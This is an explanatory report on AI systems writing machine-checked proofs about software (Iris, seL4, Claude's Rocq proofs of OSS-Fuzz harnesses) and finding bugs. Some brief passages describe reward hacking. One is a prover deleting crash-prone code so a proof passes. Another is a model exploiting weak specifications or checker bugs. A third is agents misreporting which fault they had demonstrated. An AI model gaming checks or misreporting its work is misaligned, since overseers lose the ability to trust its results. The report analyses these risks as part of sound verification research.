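| Test | Lemmas | Proved | Right at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core modules | 4,257 | all | 79.2% |
| Rust libraries | 217 | all | 73% |
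| reglang | 318 | all | 75.5% |

An earlier system, Rango, had proved only about one in eight of the reglang lemmas. The Iris results have no such baseline.

The first-attempt rates are perhaps more impressive than the totals. The software around the agent prevented it from running Rocq itself, so each first-attempt success was a complete proof written without feedback. The remaining fifth or so needed retries. One Iris lemma needed 28 of the 30 retries allowed, so a limit of 27 would have prevented the perfect score.

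The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, an average of five minutes and twenty seconds per lemma. The slowest lemma took 4.7 hours. Nobody timed people on the same lemmas, though Kan and colleagues say that a non-trivial one can take an expert hours or days. If experts averaged one hour per lemma, the whole set would take more than two working years of expert time. Many of the lemmas are simple, so the actual human time could be much lower. However, the agent can work day and night and run in many copies.

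The choice of model mattered most for long proofs. On 40 lemmas with short proofs, the open model Kimi K2.6 also succeeded every time, though it took about seven times as long as Claude Opus 4.7. On proofs of more than about fifty lines, Kimi often failed even after 30 retries, while Opus wrote correct proofs of more than two hundred lines.

*RAIN* (2026), a paper on a competing system, supports the same conclusion. It reports success rates above 90% on several sets of Rocq theorems. It also compares RAIN with general programming agents on a sample from CoqStoq, the collection that includes reglang. The agents did very well, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 slightly outperformed RAIN.

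### Why other studies report much lower rates

Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *PROMISE*, are much more pessimistic. They write that on large, interdependent projects such as seL4, language models often prove fewer than 30% of moderately difficult lemmas. The two studies they cite tested models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are several generations older than Claude Opus 4.7. The figure fairly describes those studies, but it is out of date as a limit on what AI can do.

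How a system uses a model can matter as much as the number of attempts. Ahn and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 easier and 100 harder seL4 theorems. With their version of the Selene method, which asks for whole proofs, the model solved 30 of the easier theorems and 2 of the harder ones in five attempts per theorem. With thirty attempts, it solved 40 and 5. Their own system also called the model about thirty times per theorem, but it searched step by step and showed the model earlier proofs that had developed in a similar way. It solved 77 of the easier theorems and 36 of the harder ones.

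Theorems also become harder to prove when they depend on many definitions scattered across a project. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 software-verification projects in Lean. Each model received the definitions and lemmas from other files that the original proof had used, but not the lemmas from the theorem's own file. With eight attempts and up to three rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Pro proved 41.0% of the theorems, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 31.2% and GPT-5.2 proved 12.6%. Success rates fell as the chains of definitions and lemmas behind a proof grew.

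All three models did worse when they were given the project's whole library, or as much of it as would fit in the context window. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell to 34.8%. This is another case of extra text making a model less accurate even when the relevant facts are there. An agent can avoid some of the problem by opening only the files it needs, which the models in this test could not do.

Agents do much better on small, self-contained programs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), the best of three systems proved all 32 correct entries in one set of Lean tasks and 159 of 183 in another. The second-best, Claude Code with added Lean tools, proved 31 and 136.

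Newer models, access to the project's files and feedback from the checker probably explain most of the gap between 30% and 100%. But the theorems also differed, and none of these studies ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the seL4 tests, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributed. Aria's perfect score may not carry over to seL4.

### Proofs that the models may have seen

The proofs of seL4, Iris and reglang have been public for years, so the models may have learned them in training. If so, a high score could partly reflect memory, which would help little with new software.

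Kan and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet and from the project's history, but this can't remove anything the model learned earlier. They also report that, apart from trivial one-line cases, Aria's Iris proofs differ from the originals. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.55% of AutoReal-Prover's successful proofs differed from the human versions.

These comparisons rule out simple copying, but the model may still have memorised the main idea. It could have memorised which lemma solves a problem and then generated different details. He and colleagues argue from a similar comparison that their model was not reciting proofs, since its longer proofs resembled the originals less. But longer proofs have more room to vary, so this would probably happen even if the model had memorised the outline.

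Large projects also contain near-duplicate theorems. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, their system had to prove a theorem about calls to the seL4 kernel and retrieved another with almost the same statement and exactly the same two-line proof. This can happen even when the target theorem is left out of the training or reference material. Engineers on a real project can reuse proofs in the same way, so it isn't cheating, but it makes the test easier than proving something new.

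He and colleagues' system proved 89.0% of the theorems in a randomly chosen test set, which came from the same parts of seL4 as the training examples, and 69.8% of those in parts left out of training entirely. The left-out parts were also more difficult, so unfamiliarity may account for only some of the drop. The system did much better on these parts than Sledgehammer, which proved 40.9%.

The best evidence against memorisation comes from the unfinished Lean version of Iris. Kan and colleagues chose three files that nobody had yet translated from Rocq, and Aria proved all 72 lemmas in them, 90.3% at the first attempt. These lemmas had no Lean proofs to memorise, but they did have Rocq proofs, so the result may show skill at translating proofs more than at discovering them.

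Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results. A cleaner test would use theorems about software written after the model's training ended, with no published counterpart in any proof assistant.

### Lemmas that experts had already stated

A more serious objection is that experts had done much of the intellectual work before the tests began. Aria had to prove each lemma, but experts had already written its statement, the definitions and the surrounding lemmas. Someone verifying a new program has to invent all of these. The hardest part of proving a large theorem may be finding the twenty lemmas that make it manageable, each of which then takes only a few minutes to prove.

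Two results show how much this preparation helps. When Zhang and colleagues gave AutoReal-Prover the lemmas and definitions used in the human proofs, it proved 57 of a subset of 105 theorems, compared with 24 without them. Xin and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro proved 34.8% of their main set of theorems, where it could not see the earlier lemmas from the same file, and 65% of a separate group of 100, where it could. The two groups contain different theorems, so the lemmas may not account for the whole difference.

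The size of the lemmas also affects the success rate. Aria proved 72 Lean lemmas, 90.3% of them on the first attempt. These correspond to 49 larger lemmas in the Rocq version of Iris, on which its first-attempt rate was 75.5%. Kan and colleagues recommend splitting work into smaller lemmas for an agent, but whoever does the splitting has done part of the proof.

AI systems can work out some of the intermediate conditions a proof needs. One seL4 theorem states that a routine for handling memory faults leaves certain conditions undisturbed. Human experts proved it with a single command, using five lemmas prepared for the purpose. The system built by He and colleagues used none of those lemmas. Its proof was clumsier and took 29 steps, but the model proposed four intermediate conditions of its own. It is much less clear whether systems can do this for a whole kernel, where one badly chosen invariant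 can spoil thousands of later proofs.

The tests also leave out a common difficulty in real verification, because almost every lemma in them is true. Experts have already proved these lemmas, so an agent that fails can sensibly keep trying. In new work, the statement may be false because the program or the specification contains a mistake. When seL4's developers got stuck on a proof, the cause was sometimes a fault in the C code, and further attempts at the proof would not have helped.

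## Can AI prove existing programs correct, and what does such a proof guarantee?

Experts had designed seL4 and Iris with proof in mind and had already proved the lemmas in those tests. Most software has no formal specification, and much of it contains faults. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes an attempt to prove properties of such ordinary software. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company, and Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of routines that other programs use.

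### From fuzz test to theorem

The researchers reused the fuzz tests that developers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, so nobody had to write a new specification for these libraries. Such a test, called a harness, is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. For example, a harness for an image library might try to decode the bytes as a picture file.

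Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique from the National University of Singapore, explain how software turns each harness into a theorem without human help. It combines the compiled harness with a mathematical description of the processor and the operating system, and adds the requirement that the program never crashes. The theorem is roughly this:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, and for every response that the operating system might give, the program finishes normally.*

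The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can test this statement on only a tiny fraction of those inputs. The theorem also rules out endless loops, because it holds only if the program finishes.

Many harnesses also check results. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it, and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that the library can recover every input below the limit.

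### Why the proofs concern machine code

The researchers compiled each library and its harness into one machine-code program for RISC-V, an open standard that defines what each instruction does. Claude proved the theorem about that program, so, unlike the original seL4 proof, this one doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It also doesn't require a definition of what C programs mean, which is difficult to give because the C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined.

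Working with machine code also prevents the mistake in Bentley's proof of binary search. The description of RISC-V defines 32-bit addition as wrapping around, so nobody can accidentally treat the numbers as unlimited.

However, many memory errors don't crash a program. A routine that reads one byte past the end of a list usually gets whatever is stored there. The researchers therefore compiled the C and C++ code with two sanitisers, tools that add checks to stop a program when it uses memory wrongly or performs an undefined operation. A proof that the program never crashes then shows that none of these checks ever fails.

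The theorem doesn't rule out errors that the sanitisers miss. For example, AddressSanitizer, which checks memory, generally doesn't detect a write that overflows from one field of a record into the next, so a proof that relies on it does not rule out such a write.

### What Claude proved and repaired

Claude proved 239 of these theorems, one for each harness, or entry point. The proofs total 180 million lines of Rocq, according to Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is about 33 lines per instruction.

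The whole set is about 900 times as long as the seL4 proof was in 2009. At the rates that the seL4 and CompCert experts achieved, writing it would have taken between 13,000 and 18,000 person-years. This comparison greatly overstates Claude's achievement, because people would have looked for general lemmas and written far shorter proofs, and because most of these theorems guarantee much less than seL4's. The length mostly reflects how detailed machine code is.

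Cost is still an obstacle to routine use. Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens Claude needs for each proof among the things that have to improve. They also mention reusing proofs, since many programs contain the same supporting libraries and proving the same code again for each program is wasteful. Anthropic expects better models and reused proofs to lower the cost considerably, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report.

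When Claude could not prove a theorem because the library had a real fault, it repaired the library. The software then generated a new theorem about the repaired program, and Claude proved that one. Claude found hundreds of faults this way. РБК-Украина mentions a counter that could fall below zero and make a decompression routine write outside its memory. One image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, on a machine with more than 2 GB of free memory. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to find that fault, because it tries many small inputs quickly. OpenNET reports that another fault, a buffer overflow in the widely used XML library libexpat, now has an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities.

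When the prover can edit the program, the easiest way to prove that the program never crashes is to delete the part that might crash, and Rocq would accept the proof. The researchers therefore penalised changes to the code, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged every change for auditing. These measures are sensible, but unlike the proofs, they depend on human judgement.

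Anthropic is also reporting on its own model, which it sells. This is less of a problem than usual because anyone who has a machine-checked proof can run Rocq on it. But the public release covers only 32 of the 123 libraries, including zlib and OpenSSL. No outside group seems to have published a recheck of these, and Lim and colleagues examined what the theorems state, not whether the proofs pass. For the other 91 libraries, readers have to rely on the company's account. The total of 123 also gives little idea of how often the method would succeed elsewhere, since OSS-Fuzz covers about a thousand projects.

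### What the theorems leave out

Most phones use ARM processors, and most servers and personal computers use Intel's x86 instructions. A compiler produces different machine code for each, so a proof about a program compiled for RISC-V does not strictly apply to the version on someone's laptop. The versions people normally run also lack the sanitisers' checks. Most faults come from the source code and would appear on every processor, so the proof is still good evidence about the other versions.

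The 64 MB limit excludes some real faults, including the one in Bloch's binary search, which needs a list of more than a billion elements. If the harness filled the list with 32-bit numbers from its input, the list could have at most about 17 million elements, and low + high could never overflow. Claude could then correctly prove that the program never crashes, even though it still contained the faulty line. The researchers can raise the limit, but they then have to regenerate the theorem and prove it again.

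The theorems also apply only to programs that run as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and that contain all of their library code in one file. Many real programs run several threads at once or load libraries as they start. Aria's results on Iris suggest that AI systems can reason about threads when experts have done the preparatory work. Without that work, reasoning about threads in ordinary compiled code would probably be much harder.

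The most important gap is that a harness uses a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream, but it mistakenly checks the number of bytes requested against the stream's total length. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The whole stream remains at the first read, so the mistake does no harm and the theorem is true.

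Suppose another program opens a stream of 64 bytes and makes two 40-byte reads from it. Only 24 bytes remain for the second read, but the function compares 40 with 64, allows the request, and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream. The program used the library correctly, and the proof about the harness is also correct, but the proof does not cover a second read.

Lim and colleagues measured how much of the real library each harness uses, for 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs. On average, the harness called 22.1% of the functions that the library makes available to other programs. They also had AI agents write broader harnesses, which choose the sequence of permitted calls according to the input. The table shows the percentage of functions that each kind of harness calls in six of the libraries.

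| Library | Use | Original harness | Broader harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgif | writing GIF images | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| zlib | compression | 58.0 | 93.2 |
| bzip2 | compression | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| zstd | compression | 30.3 | 90.4 |
| libpcap | capturing network traffic | 9.4 | 88.7 |
| cJSON | reading and writing JSON data | 6.5 | 100.0 |

These percentages probably understate how much code the original proofs cover. One call to a function that reads a JSON file can run most of the JSON-reading code, but it counts as only one function. On the other hand, a harness that calls every function may still call them in only one order.

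Lim and colleagues report finding new bugs when they fuzzed libraries with the broader harnesses, but give no details. They have not proved theorems about these harnesses, which would be harder. A prover can follow a fixed sequence of calls step by step from a freshly opened stream, but for sequences of any length it needs an invariant that holds after every permitted call. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end of the stream, and the faulty read function breaks it.

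Finally, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. An image decoder that turned every file into a black rectangle would satisfy the theorem unless its harness checked the image against an expected result.

### The trusted base

A proof about software depends on assumptions that it doesn't establish. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold. For the Claude proofs, it includes the harness, the exact statement of the theorem, the mathematical description of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq's checker, and the computer that runs the checker. It doesn't include Claude, because Rocq checks the proofs Claude writes.

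Faults in the trusted base are a practical problem. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and his colleagues at the University of Washington examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that had machine-checked proofs. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. They found no faults in the protocols that the proofs covered.

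This result shows the value of verification as well as its limits, because the proofs eliminated faults where they applied. Tests of the CompCert compiler support the same conclusion. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and their colleagues reported using randomly generated C programs to find bugs in every compiler they tested. They found some faults in the parts of CompCert without proofs, but no wrong translations by its verified part in about six years of processor time.

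More recent cases follow the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that someone had proved correct in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need while they run. The proof assumed that the runtime was correct. Anthropic's approach has an advantage here because a theorem about the complete machine code also covers the supporting code inside the program.

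*Keel* (2026) compares a verified proof checker with an unverified one. Both run inside the Linux kernel and check proofs that small programs supplied by users are safe to run there. The researchers fuzzed each checker with about 64 million altered proofs. The verified checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while fuzzing exposed five listed bugs in the unverified one. The researchers fuzzed the verified checker because its correctness proof assumes that the compiler and real memory behave as mathematically described, and fuzzing can test that assumption.

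Sometimes the proof is about a simplified model of the program, not the program itself. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. People wrote it by hand in four person-weeks in 2025, and the company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of such a proof. Because the proof was about a model, the C++ code could still have behaved differently. The company later proved that the model and the code are equivalent.

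### Wrong and empty specifications

As Brooks pointed out, a proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, which may not describe what people wanted. For example, if the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in increasing order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

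A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it. This happens when its assumptions contradict each other. If a binary search has to work only on lists with a negative number of elements, any program passes, because there are no such lists. A contradiction among fifty assumptions about a kernel is much harder to see. One precaution is to prove that at least one input satisfies all the assumptions. Another is to break the program on purpose and check whether the proof still succeeds.

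Experts get specifications wrong too. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verification company Cryspen, reported that Cryspen's specification of ML-KEM had described a different function from the official standard since August 2024. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, meant to resist attack by quantum computers. Nobody had noticed the error because the project had told its proof tool to accept the relevant part without checking it, even though its status page listed that part as verified. Completing the proof would have required the code and the specification to match, but both could still have differed from the standard.

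Language models often make such mistakes. In 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues published VERINA, a collection of 189 programming tasks in Lean, and asked models to write the specifications as well as the programs and proofs. The best model's specifications were both correct and complete only about half the time. Those models are now more than a year old, and later ones probably do better. Training can also encourage the problem, because a model rewarded whenever a verifier accepts its program may learn to exploit a weak specification instead of solving the task.

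Metz, in the New York Times, gives this as a reason why verifying software is harder for AI than proving theorems in mathematics, where the rules have been settled for centuries. Designers also cannot foresee everything that users and attackers will do. Knowing what code is meant to do helps an AI find faults as well as prove theorems, as in Anthropic's tests on old bugs (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026).

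### Specifications that need little writing

One reply to this objection is that some useful properties hardly need specifying. Nobody wants a picture decoder to read outside its memory, so the same requirement works for every library. A large share of serious security faults in C programs are memory errors of this kind, and proving them absent would be valuable even if the program still had other faults. But as the invented stream library shows, even when the requirement is as obvious as "never crash", someone still has to specify how other programs may use the library.

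A specification can also be an existing reference that the program has to match. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. Proving conformance goes well beyond showing that the program never crashes.

The format's checksum, a number used to detect damaged data, shows the difference. RFC 1950 defines it with two running totals, A and B, which start at 1 and 0. For each byte, the program adds the byte to A, then adds the new A to B. After each addition, it keeps only the remainder from dividing by 65,521. The letters "abc" have the values 97, 98 and 99, so A becomes 98, 196 and 295, while B becomes 98, 294 and 589.

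Division is slow, so the usual zlib code takes the remainders only once every 5,552 bytes. This is safe only if neither total outgrows a 32-bit number in between. In the worst case, both totals start at 65,520 and every byte is 255. After *n* bytes, B is then

65,520(*n* + 1) + 255*n*(*n* + 1)/2

For *n* = 5,552 this comes to 4,294,690,200, just under the limit of 4,294,967,295. For *n* = 5,553 it is 4,296,171,735, which is too large.

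If a programmer had written 5,553 by mistake, an attempt to prove that the code matches RFC 1950 would fail. Random testing would almost certainly miss the error, because the checksum would be wrong only for very unusual data. The program would not crash, because C allows unsigned numbers to wrap round. A harness that compressed and decompressed the data could also miss the error, since both halves might compute the same wrong checksum.

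RFC 1950 is written in English, however, and someone had to translate it into logic. That translation has to be trusted, although it should be much shorter and simpler than the code. A program that matches a reference also reproduces the reference's mistakes, so if a company proves that a new program behaves exactly like the old one, the new program will give the same wrong answers as the old one.

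A reference may also be hard to state exactly. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, together with a proof that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves. OpenNET reports that the researchers tested the description by comparing it with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 disagreements. These came from unusual cases the researchers already knew about, but they show that a program can match its specification perfectly without matching the software the specification describes.

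### Proofs that nobody can read

Reading all 180 million lines at one line per second, without a break, would take almost six years. Nobody will do this, and checking correctness doesn't require it. Few people have read the whole seL4 proof either. People do need to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and any axioms (statements accepted without proof).

The guarantee then depends entirely on the checker. Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in the kernel of Rocq. A person who hit such a bug would probably become suspicious when an impossible theorem was easy to prove. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs has less reason to stop, and it makes far more attempts. There is no evidence that Claude exploited a bug in Rocq, but the risk grows with the amount of unread proof.

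A good safeguard is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Mathematicians had an unusually large proof to try this on, about 17 million lines of Lean, in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The organisation that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof a day later. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the check on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*.

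Separate kernels don't protect against every error. If they all follow the same written description of Lean's logic, they will share any mistake in it. They will also all accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) pointed out that when Alpöge made his announcement, mathematicians still had to confirm that the last theorem in the code was Riemann's hypothesis. Two organisations had reviewed the code by the next day, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Their task was easier in one respect than reviewing a theorem about software. Riemann's hypothesis takes one sentence to state and uses definitions that mathematicians know well, whereas each of Claude's theorems about libraries refers to thousands of machine instructions and a description of Linux.

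Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, as well as whether it is. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the computer is much pickier than he is, but that he did not yet understand the proof. People who use libexpat mostly want it not to fail, so it matters less to them if a proof is unreadable.

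The engineers who maintain a library lose more when a proof is unreadable, because the invariants in a readable proof explain why the code works and help them see what a change might break. With 600,000 lines of generated proof, they would probably have to ask an AI for that explanation. Even a small change to the source, or a new version of the compiler, produces different machine code and so a new theorem to prove. An agent can try to prove it, but the library's developers then depend on having and paying for such an agent at every release.

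People still have to judge whether the theorem is the right one, which brings back the human limits that machine-checked proofs were supposed to avoid. Lim and colleagues checked their broader harnesses by hand against the libraries' documentation. They left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each offers more than 2,000 functions to other programs. They judged that a harness covering so many functions would be too large for people to review properly, and that nobody should trust a specification that people haven't reviewed.

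## Do AI systems find faults that people and older tools missed?

One input that makes a program misbehave is enough to show that the program is faulty, even without a full specification of what it should do. AI systems now find thousands of faults this way. Whether they do this better than people depends on whether they are compared with one expert working on the same code or with years of human review of the same software. Researchers have good measurements of AI against older tools, such as fuzzers, but very few against individual experts.

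### Faults that cause no crash

Fuzzers are best at finding faults that make a program crash. A logic bug lets the program keep running but makes it break a rule it should follow, as when a database leaves a matching row out of a query's results. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs.

According to Help Net Security, the test used 21 real bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database SQLite, eight from a PNG image library, and four from two compression libraries. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix, and the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if one of those inputs gave different results in the fixed and unfixed versions. Each method had three runs per bug, and the researchers scored each run only after it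 ended, so the model could not use the score as a guide.

In code review, an agent reads the code, identifies possible faults and tests for them. In an informal correctness proof, the model writes an argument in ordinary language that the code is correct, without using a proof checker, and looks for places where the argument fails. The other two methods combine the model with fuzzing or symbolic execution. In half of the trials, the researchers also gave the model the rule that the code broke.

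| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Once the model had the rule, it could follow the code's logic well enough to find nearly every bug, so its main difficulty was working out what the code was meant to do. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion.

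However, the rule is a large hint, because SQLite has to obey thousands of rules and giving the model one of them also reveals that the code breaks it. In the blind trials, the model may have understood the right rule without suspecting that it was broken. A further test could separate these explanations by giving the model a long list of true rules, only one of which the code breaks. With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 is also too small to show that code review is better than informal proof.

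The poor results for fuzzing are easier to explain. A fuzzer can't detect a wrong answer unless someone has turned the rule into an automatic check. Even then, it has to generate one of the rare inputs that make the program break the rule.

### Newer models and remembered bugs

Later models did much better at blind code review. The researchers tested nine models on 21 bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

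Some of this improvement could come from memory, since the bugs were public. To check, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. The researchers also asked about bugs they had made up. Sonnet 5 claimed to remember these about as often as the real ones, so its recall of three real bugs is weak evidence of memory.

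Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. Mythos 5.2 found five of these by reviewing the code, compared with one for Opus 4.5 and none for Sonnet 4.5, so memory does not explain all of the improvement. Mythos 5.2 did better on the other twelve, finding ten. Opus 4.5 also did better on those twelve, finding four although it recognised none of them, so they may be easier to find.

### Working out a function's purpose from its callers

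If the hard part is knowing what a piece of code should do, the rest of the program may help. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that works out the purpose of each function from the code that calls it.

The system uses the structure of Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969. The basic statement, {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true afterwards. For example, if x is greater than 0 and the code sets y to x + 1, then y is greater than 1 afterwards. When every function has a statement like this, an analyst can check each function separately, assuming that the functions it calls satisfy their own statements.

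People usually have to write these statements. A language model can write them too, but if it reads only the function, it may describe a fault as intended behaviour. Ding and colleagues found an example in CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic built with its agent Claude Code. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters, but the list omits the "n" in `nullptr`. A model that read only this function wrote a specification that required the early rejection. When the model also read the calling code, its specification required the function to recognise all the standard keywords, which the function fails to do.

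FM-Agent works in three stages:

1. It starts with the functions where the program begins and works down through the functions they call. For each one, a language model writes in English what the callers guarantee beforehand and what they need afterwards.
2. The model goes through the function a block at a time and works out what must be true after each block. If the final conditions don't satisfy the callers' needs, it records a possible bug.
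3. An agent writes inputs for the whole program to trigger the bug. If ten attempts fail, the system drops the bug from its report.

When a function has two callers, one guaranteeing P₁ and needing Q₁ and the other guaranteeing P₂ and needing Q₂, the basic rule is that the function may assume "P₁ or P₂" and must ensure "Q₁ and Q₂". Taken literally, this can require too much. If one caller needs a sorting function to return ascending order and the other needs descending order, the function would have to return both at once. FM-Agent has the language model combine the callers' needs in words, which can avoid such conflicts but is not exact.

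The analysis is not sound, so a function that passes may still be faulty. In a preliminary test, Claude Code correctly predicted the results of short functions in 438 of 444 cases. If it were equally reliable on each block, and its errors were independent, it would get an entire 50-block path right only about half the time. The tests in the third stage catch false alarms but not missed bugs. If all the callers share a wrong assumption, the specification will probably contain it too.

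Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four systems totalling 277,000 lines of code. It confirmed 522 new bugs in about two days, using 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 6.5 million per bug. Of these bugs, 339 were in CCC. A simpler version, which wrote specifications from the functions alone and then just asked the model whether the code met them, found 57 in CCC. Both versions used the same final tests, so the difference came from the specifications, FM-Agent's block-by-block reasoning or both.

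AI agents had written all four systems, so the 522 bugs are weak evidence of what human reviewers miss. But three of the systems had already been through substantial testing. The developers of one, a machine-learning framework, had checked it with 411 tests, a comparison with an established framework and a review by several AI agents, and FM-Agent still found 141 bugs in it.

### AI against older tools

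The best direct comparison between an AI system and an older tool comes from Google. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that check new changes to V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for software like V8. BigSleep is an AI agent that reads the changes and writes a test for each possible bug it finds. The table covers April to September 2026.

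| What is counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The lead changes twice between BigSleep, an AI system, and Fuzzilli, a specialised fuzzer, depending on which reports are counted. Many of BigSleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security, while Fuzzilli's total included duplicates. On the strictest count, BigSleep is slightly ahead. This is a hard test for the AI system because Google already tests the software heavily.

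The two systems also found different bugs, with only about 25% of the vulnerabilities overlapping in the bug records. This method tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of roughly 60%. On either estimate, switching off the fuzzer would leave many faults undiscovered, and Groß recommends using both systems. He does not compare the cost per bug, because nobody had tuned either system to keep it low.

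Companies have made larger claims with less evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' system NOVA reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were of the kinds that fuzzers usually find, and many of the others were faults that cause no crash, such as missing permission checks. The company did not name any of the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Amazon says that its proof-based tool, Project C2, finds bugs that language models miss. iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder* reports that the tool found about 800 bugs in 22 projects. Both companies' claims could be true if the methods find different faults, as they did on V8.

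In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, an independently scored competition. The organisers planted faults in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair them without human help. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score. Together, the systems found 54 planted faults, roughly four-fifths of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 faults that the organisers had not planted.

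The organisers knew where the planted faults were, so they could count the faults that the systems missed as well as those they found. But the final did not test AI separately from older tools. The winning system, ATLANTIS, combined language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution. There was also no human comparison, because no experts searched the same programs.

Later systems have improved on this combination. In Code-Augur, for example, whenever the agent decides that a piece of code is safe, it writes down the condition that makes the code safe, and a fuzzer then tries to break that condition. This gives the fuzzer a rule to test even where a fault would not cause a crash. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than earlier agent systems, including ATLANTIS, on two collections of faults.

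### AI against years of human review

The Linux kernel is a good place to look for faults that people have missed. It has more than 40 million lines of code, thousands of programmers have worked on it since 1991, and fuzzers test it continuously. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes OpenAI's October 2026 survey of the kernel, which used agents running on a model it had not yet released.

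The agents first selected the parts most important for security, about 7% of the code, or roughly 2.8 million lines. Within 12 hours they had reported 2,308 possible bugs. Other agents then tried to trigger each one and succeeded with 1,724, or 74.7%. The whole project, including later work to assess how serious the faults were, cost about $1.2 million.

Human reviewers found mistakes in the agents' reports. In an early run, agents claimed to have demonstrated 200 faults assigned to them in advance, but 20 of the demonstrations relied on a different fault from the one reported. Those other faults were real and previously unknown, but a maintainer who repaired only the reported fault would have left the other in place. OpenAI added an independent check to catch such errors.

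In Anthropic's bug tests, the models also found 316 faults beyond the 21 in the benchmark, in old versions of the same projects. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known to the maintainers, which leaves 127 that people had apparently not reported. A language model checked the faults and removed duplicates, so the final number may change. Help Net Security reports that, in separate work, informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs are safe to run, and several dozen in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.

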